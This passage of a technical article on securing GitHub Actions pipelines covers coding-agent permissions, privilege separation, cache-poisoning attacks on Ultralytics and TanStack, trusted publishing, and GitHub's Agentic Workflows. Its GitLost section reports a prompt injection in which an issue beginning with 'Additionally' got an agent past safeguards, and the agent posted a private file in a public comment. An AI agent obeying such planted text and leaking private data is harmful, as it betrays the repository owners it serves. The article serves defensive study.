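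A company may now be able to run the tests without giving up control. A workflow that uses the job token acts as a built-in bot account. GitHub announced in June 2026 (*Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*) that this bot's pull requests can start workflows once a person with write access approves. A company could let Claude use the job token to open the pull request as the bot, then have someone with write access read the change and approve the run.

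Anthropic's app has permission to change workflow files, but the action relies only on the app's permissions for code, issues and pull requests. Several Claude features share the app, and GitHub doesn't let customers accept only some of an app's permissions. A company that wants to be sure Claude can't edit workflow files can create its own app with just those three permissions, though Claude could still change the makefile.

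The permissions an app lists may not match what its agent can do. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Agent unable to write to GitHub*, a user reports that their agent couldn't open a pull request, even though the connector for OpenAI's Codex had permission to write code and workflow files.

| Agent | Does its push start workflows? | Does a person have to approve the run? | Can it change workflow files? |
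|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Only after approval, by default | Yes, unless an administrator turns this off | Apparently, since GitHub tells reviewers to look for such changes |
| Claude Code action using Anthropic's app | Yes | Anthropic describes no such step | The app has permission, but the action doesn't rely on it |
| Claude Code action using the job token | No, but a pull request from the bot can | Yes, for the bot's pull requests | Usually not |

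### Agents that reach further than one repository

Claude Code can also run in a cloud session outside the pipeline. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that such a session can access every repository that the connected person's GitHub account can see, including those without Anthropic's app installed. If a developer can write to parcels and 30 other repositories, a session for fixing parcels may be able to push to all of them and use their pipelines. Removing the app from a repository doesn't prevent this, so the company has to restrict the developer's own account.

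An agent may also be able to start another agent. GitHub's agentic workflows, which run AI agents on GitHub Actions, can start a Copilot session and give it a task. According to GitHub's *Copilot Cloud Agent*, this requires a separate personal access token, so an administrator has to set it up deliberately. With the token in place, a reviewer assessing what the first agent can do also has to consider what Copilot can do.

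The four questions have these answers when the agent is the author:

| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cloud function | The agent | The agent, from the roles it may pass | The agent, or an event it connects to the function | The agent, or anyone the code sends data to |
| Existing code interpreter | The agent | Whoever attached the interpreter's role | The agent | The agent, in the response |
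| Commit from Copilot | The agent | The maintainers, or the agent if it changes the workflow file | The person who approves the run | Anyone who can read the log, or anyone the code sends data to |
| Commit from Claude through Anthropic's app | The agent | The maintainers, or the agent if it can change the workflow file | The agent, by pushing | The same people |

### Limiting what an agent can launch

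The parcel agent's interpreter only needs to draw charts, and the agent can send the data along with the code, so the interpreter doesn't need a role. BeyondTrust recommends creating interpreters and browsers without roles wherever the work allows. If the interpreter had no role, the agent's attempt to read the shift table through it would fail, as its first query did.

If the code does need access to AWS, the company can give the interpreter only permissions that the agent already has, so the agent gains nothing by launching code there. This is harder when agents share an interpreter. If one agent has 4 permissions, another has 10 and they have 3 in common, the shared interpreter should have no more than those 3. Otherwise at least one agent could use it to do something its own permissions don't allow. The company can avoid the problem by creating a separate interpreter for each agent.

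When an interpreter needs more permissions than its callers, the company has to control who can invoke it. The company can name the permitted interpreters in each agent's policy, but another policy in the account may allow every interpreter. For many AWS resources, an administrator can attach a policy to the resource itself that lists who may use it. Sonrai found in 2025 that AgentCore didn't support this, and recommended a service control policy that blocks everyone except a named role. Service control policies apply across the organisation's accounts, so the developer who creates an interpreter usually can't add one.

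Limiting both of parcels' secrets to the main branch and having a person review every change to that branch works as well against coding agents as it does against stolen developer accounts. The company can then let the tests run without approval, provided the build job has no other valuable credentials.

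## Pipelines that keep untrusted input away from secrets

A company can limit its secrets to the main branch, but some tasks need both a stranger's code and a credential. For example, posting test results on a stranger's pull request requires running the stranger's code and then commenting with a token that has write access. *Privilege separation* splits such a task between two programs. The first handles the untrusted input without any credentials, and the second holds the credentials and accepts only a small result from the first, which it checks before using.

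OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote servers, has worked this way since 2002. Its server needs super-user powers to log people in, but it must also process data from anyone who connects. Before login, a process with almost no permissions handles that data. This process can send only a few kinds of request to a privileged process called the monitor, such as a request to check a password. An attacker who exploits a bug in the network code therefore controls only the unprivileged process.

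### Posting test results for a stranger's code

GitHub Security Lab recommended a pipeline like this in its article on pwn requests, and GitHub still presents it as correct usage in the documentation for CodeQL, its code scanner. The pipeline relies on the workflow_run trigger, which starts one workflow when another finishes.

Suppose the delivery company wants every pull request to parcels to get a comment with the number of tests passed and the percentage of the code they covered. It writes two workflows with one job each:

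1. A stranger opens a pull request. GitHub starts the *test job* through pull_request, with a read-only job token and no secrets.
2. The test job builds the stranger's code and runs the tests. It writes three numbers to a file: the pull request's number, the tests passed and the percentage covered. GitHub stores the file as an *artifact*, which remains available after the job ends.
3. GitHub starts the *comment job* through workflow_run. It takes the workflow file from main and gives the job a token that can post comments.
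4. The comment job downloads the file, checks that it contains three whole numbers within sensible limits, and posts the comment.

The stranger controls everything in the test job and can put anything in the artifact, but the comment job's check lets only three numbers through. In the notation for effective authority, no arrow leads from the stranger to the comment job.

### Mistakes that undo the separation

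The separation fails if the comment job runs anything from the artifact. Suppose a developer wants the comment to include a screenshot of the new website, so the test job saves the built program and the comment job runs it to take the screenshot. The stranger's code then runs with the comment job's token and any secrets the job receives.

A job can also run the stranger's code by accident. If it unpacks the artifact over its own copy of the repository, a file from the artifact may replace a script that the job runs later. Some workflows also write outside text into the file where GitHub keeps environment variables for a job's later steps. Woodruff (2025), in *Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, shows that text with several lines can set additional variables, including one that makes later programs load the attacker's code.

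The new version of checkout also won't fetch a fork's code in workflow_run workflows that a pull request triggered. But according to GitHub, it doesn't stop a job from downloading and running an artifact.

The comment job can also go wrong by trusting the pull request number in the file. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) explains that GitHub doesn't supply this number to workflow_run when the pull request comes from a fork, which is why it is in the file. GitHub Security Lab describes reading the number from the file as safe. A number can't run commands, but the stranger can enter another pull request's number and make a comment about passing tests appear there. If the job also labeled pull requests as ready to merge, the stranger could get that label added to one that had failed its tests. To prevent this, the comment job can compare the pull request's latest commit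 with the commit that GitHub recorded for the test job.

The third mistake is letting the stranger's code write to a cache that privileged jobs use. GitHub gives pull_request runs a separate part of the cache, so the test job can't change what main's workflows load. A developer could lose that protection by switching the test job to a trigger that runs in main's context, even after removing every secret. Houwing notes that Adnan Khan showed in 2024 how a workflow with a read-only token and no secrets could poison the cache and attack release workflows. Khan later described the same attack route in Cline's repository.

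GitHub closed most of this route in June 2026. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a workflow now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone who isn't a collaborator can trigger it. If the workflow tries to save to that cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues. Workflows started by a push or a schedule can still write to the cache.

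Maintainers can turn the restriction off for a workflow or job. The restriction also doesn't help if a trusted workflow installs a malicious package, since the package's code can write to the cache with that workflow's access. Jobs can also share files outside GitHub's cache. If an organisation reuses its own machines between jobs, a stranger's job may leave files on a machine that later runs a privileged job.

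| Arrangement | Who writes the work | Who chooses the identity | Who starts it | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test job | The stranger | GitHub, which allows only a read-only token | The stranger, by opening the pull request | Anyone who can read the log, and the comment job |
| Comment job as intended | The maintainers | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, indirectly, when the test job finishes | Anyone who can read the comment |
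| Comment job that runs the artifact | The stranger | The maintainers, in the workflow file | The stranger, in the same way | Anyone the code sends data to |
| Release job that loads a poisoned cache | The maintainers, but the attacker supplies some of the packages | The maintainers, in the workflow file | Whoever normally starts a release | Everyone who installs the release, and anyone the code sends data to |

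### Ultralytics

In December 2024 an attacker used a poisoned cache to put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision with about 68 million downloads. The attacker first broke into a workflow separate from the release workflow, but the two shared a cache.

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained a command. A workflow for formatting code ran on pull_request_target and inserted the name into a shell command.
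2. The attacker's command ran with the workflow's credentials. According to Woodruff, the attacker took the job token, a personal access token for the project's bot, an old PyPI token and a token for the cache.
3. The attacker stored altered packages in the cache. Woodruff notes that a cache token remained valid for six hours, even after the job's machine had shut down.
4. The release workflow loaded the altered packages. They added the miner to the release, and the workflow published it on PyPI.

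The first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared at 20:51 UTC on 4 December and stayed up for just over 12 hours. The workflow published a second, 8.3.42, about three and a half hours after the first was removed, and it stayed up for an hour.

The attacker then published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 without using the pipeline. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) attributes them to an API token that Ultralytics hadn't revoked, possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. The token could still publish packages, even though the release workflow no longer needed it.

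GitHub's 2026 restriction would have stopped the formatting workflow from writing to the cache, but it might not have prevented the malicious releases, because the attacker also had the bot's token. Woodruff thinks the attacker probably used the bot to start the release and remove a check on who could publish. Someone able to edit workflow files could also have stolen secrets directly.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, described the attack as sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, reports Woodruff's objections that the attacker had used a ready-made script, that the same Ultralytics component had had another flaw of exactly this type earlier that year, and that the signing had worked correctly. The signing produces an *attestation*, a signed record of the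 workflow and commit that a package came from. The first two releases did come from Ultralytics' workflow, but an attestation doesn't show what was in the cache.

The attestations did help investigators confirm that the first two releases had come through the pipeline. The last two had none, which pointed to a stolen token.

### Requiring approval for a release

GitHub lets administrators require a reviewer's approval before a job can use an environment. In parcels, the company could put the production key in such an environment. GitHub would then pause each deploy job and withhold the key until one of the chosen reviewers approved. Schütze (2026), in *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*, suggests also forbidding people from approving their own releases, so that an attacker who steals one account can't use it to both start and approve a release.

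A reviewer could have read all of Ultralytics' public source code without finding the miner, because according to Jocher it was never in the repository. A careful reviewer might have noticed that someone had removed the check on who could publish. But an attacker who poisoned the cache and then waited for an ordinary release wouldn't have left even that clue.

### Replacing stored credentials with short-lived ones

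An approval step doesn't help if an attacker already has a copy of a publishing token. A pipeline can avoid storing one by using *OpenID Connect*, a standard that lets one service vouch for an identity to another. *Trusted publishing* applies it to package indexes such as PyPI and npm:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the package, and optionally which environment the job must use.
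2. When the release job runs, it asks GitHub for a signed token stating its repository, workflow and environment.
3. The job sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, PyPI returns a credential that soon expires and works only for that package. The job uses it to upload the release.

PyPI's comparison checks the workflow that was launched, but not who wrote the code it runs. If a job may request the token, any code running in that job can request it too. InfoQ (2026) describes such an attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. On 11 May 2026, attackers used an unsafe pull_request_target workflow and a poisoned cache to obtain tokens that could be used to publish to npm. They released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes without stealing an npm password or stored token.

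A project can reduce this risk by building the package in one job and publishing it from another, with only the publishing job allowed to request the token. The publishing job uploads the package without running it. Malicious code in the build then can't get the token, but it can still alter the package before it is uploaded.

The environment setting is easy to overlook. PyPI found that it gave no warning when a project used an environment on GitHub without requiring it in PyPI's own settings. An attacker who could edit the workflow file could then remove the environment, avoid the reviewer's approval, and still get a valid credential. The Ultralytics attack did not involve this gap.

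Maintainers also have to delete the old tokens. PyPI accepts them alongside trusted publishing because some platforms don't support the newer method. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI proposed looking for tokens that go unused while a project releases through trusted publishing, since the project can probably revoke them.

### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

In the attacks on triage agents, the agent's tools could often reach the model key or job token. GitHub's Agentic Workflows product applies privilege separation to AI agents. GitHub assumed that the agent would try to misuse whatever it could reach, so it designed the product to keep all credentials out of the agent's container (*Under the hood*, 2026).

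The agent still has to use services that require credentials, so GitHub puts other programs between the agent and those services. One program holds the model key and forwards the agent's requests to the model. Another holds the credentials for the agent's tools, and a firewall limits which sites the agent can contact. The agent can read most of the runner's files, because coding tasks need compilers and other tools. GitHub makes those files read-only and hides selected folders.

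The agent also can't change anything on GitHub directly:

1. The agent reads the issue or code through a read-only connection.
2. If it wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a description of that action, which GitHub stores for later.
3. After the agent has finished, ordinary programs check the requests. They reject types of action that the maintainers haven't allowed and enforce limits, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove secrets and can remove web addresses.
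4. Separate jobs with the necessary permissions carry out the remaining requests.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents these checks. GitHub also filters what the agent may read. According to GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, this second filter hides issues and other content based on the author's relationship to the project and on who has vetted the content. Rewording malicious text doesn't get it past this filter, but the maintainers of a triage agent can't hide every issue opened by someone unknown.

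### GitLost

The security company Noma tested this design in GitLost, published in July 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the workflow Noma attacked, which started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue, could post a comment, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

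Noma opened an issue in a public repository to ask the agent for the contents of a private file. GitHub's safeguards initially prevented the leak, but when the request began with "Additionally", the agent complied and posted the file's contents in a public comment.

The agent could read untrusted text, reach private data and publish a result, a combination that the Agents Rule of Two forbids. The separation of credentials held, because Noma didn't steal a token or perform a forbidden type of action. The workflow's maintainers had allowed the agent to comment, and a check for secrets isn't meant to reject ordinary text from a private file.

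Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the configuration, while Levi says that no code change can fix the flaw. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but the administrator could have limited the agent to the public repository, leaving it nothing private to reveal. In March, GitHub had announced plans for controls that distinguish public from private repositories, and these might have blocked the attack.

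### The changes GitHub described in July 2026

Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, summarise the protections that GitHub had added in the preceding months. Ose and Steindler work at GitHub, which also owns npm. They don't present any single change as a complete solution, because these attacks usually combine several weaknesses and a defender can stop one by removing any weakness it depends on. Besides the changes to checkout, the rules on who may trigger workflows and the read-only cache, their list includes:

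| Change | What it does | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary limit on important npm accounts | Makes an account read-only for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code | Nobody |
| Delay in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies | Waits three days before proposing a new version | Nobody |
| npm version 12 | Turns off packages' installation scripts by default | Users, who have to upgrade |
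| Network firewall for GitHub Actions, in preview | Records where jobs send data | Project owners, who have to check the records |
| Trusted publishing from CircleCI, another CI service | Replaces stored npm tokens | Package maintainers |
| Staged publishing on npm | Holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor | Package maintainers |

Several of these changes would have limited earlier attacks. The tampered Cline release relied on an installation script, which npm 12 wouldn't run by default. PyPI removed the first two malicious Ultralytics releases within a day, so a project that waited three days to install new releases would have skipped both. The delay works only if someone else finds the malware during that time.

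Staged publishing addresses the weakness that the TanStack attackers exploited. An attacker who controls the release workflow can submit a malicious version but can't complete the maintainer's approval. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing. A maintainer could still approve a malicious version without inspecting it.

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that the strongest protections, staged and trusted publishing, are optional, while the automatic ones are more moderate. It also reports criticism of the 72-hour limit. One commenter had paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of a package's only author, and could then have reset the author's password and sent code to about 70,000 companies. The commenter argued that a delay wouldn't have helped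 and that npm should let authors sign their packages instead.

Another commenter replied that a compromised build system would sign malicious packages too. The Ultralytics attestations support this in cases where the pipeline does the signing. A signature made on the author's computer would be harder to forge, but would add little protection if the author signed whatever the pipeline had built.

### The costs of separation

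The two-workflow design takes more work to write and maintain than a single job. GitHub Security Lab acknowledges this and suggests the `pull_request_target` trigger for workflows that only comment and never fetch the contributor's code. However, public projects may now have to allow that trigger explicitly.

Requiring a person's approval slows contributions more. Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval from an automated review blocks every attack they studied, but the contributor then gets no review. If a maintainer approves the run, the agent is exposed to the same attacks.

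Too many approvals can also be a problem. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors, not only first-time ones. Suppose parcels receives 40 outside pull requests a week, 5 of them from first-time contributors, and each needs three rounds of changes. Because an approval covers only the current commit, the stricter rule raises approvals from 15 to 120 a week. Someone approving that many runs will probably read each one less carefully.

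Some projects ask maintainers to add a label such as "safe to test" before a privileged workflow runs. GitHub Security Lab accepts this only as a temporary fix. Maintainers can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to push new code after a maintainer adds the label but before the workflow starts.

Separation can reduce the need for these approvals. The test job in parcels has no secrets, so an attacker gains little by running code there except free computing power. If the company can tolerate that, it can let the test job run automatically and have its reviewers concentrate on merges and releases.

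Those reviewers still can't rely on the comment job's results. The job checks that it received three plausible numbers, but a stranger's pull request can make the test job report that every test passed without running any. An agent's pull request can also pass all of GitHub's automatic checks and still contain a security flaw. Before merging either pull request, a maintainer has to read the code and run the tests from a version of the workflow that the contributor couldn't change.
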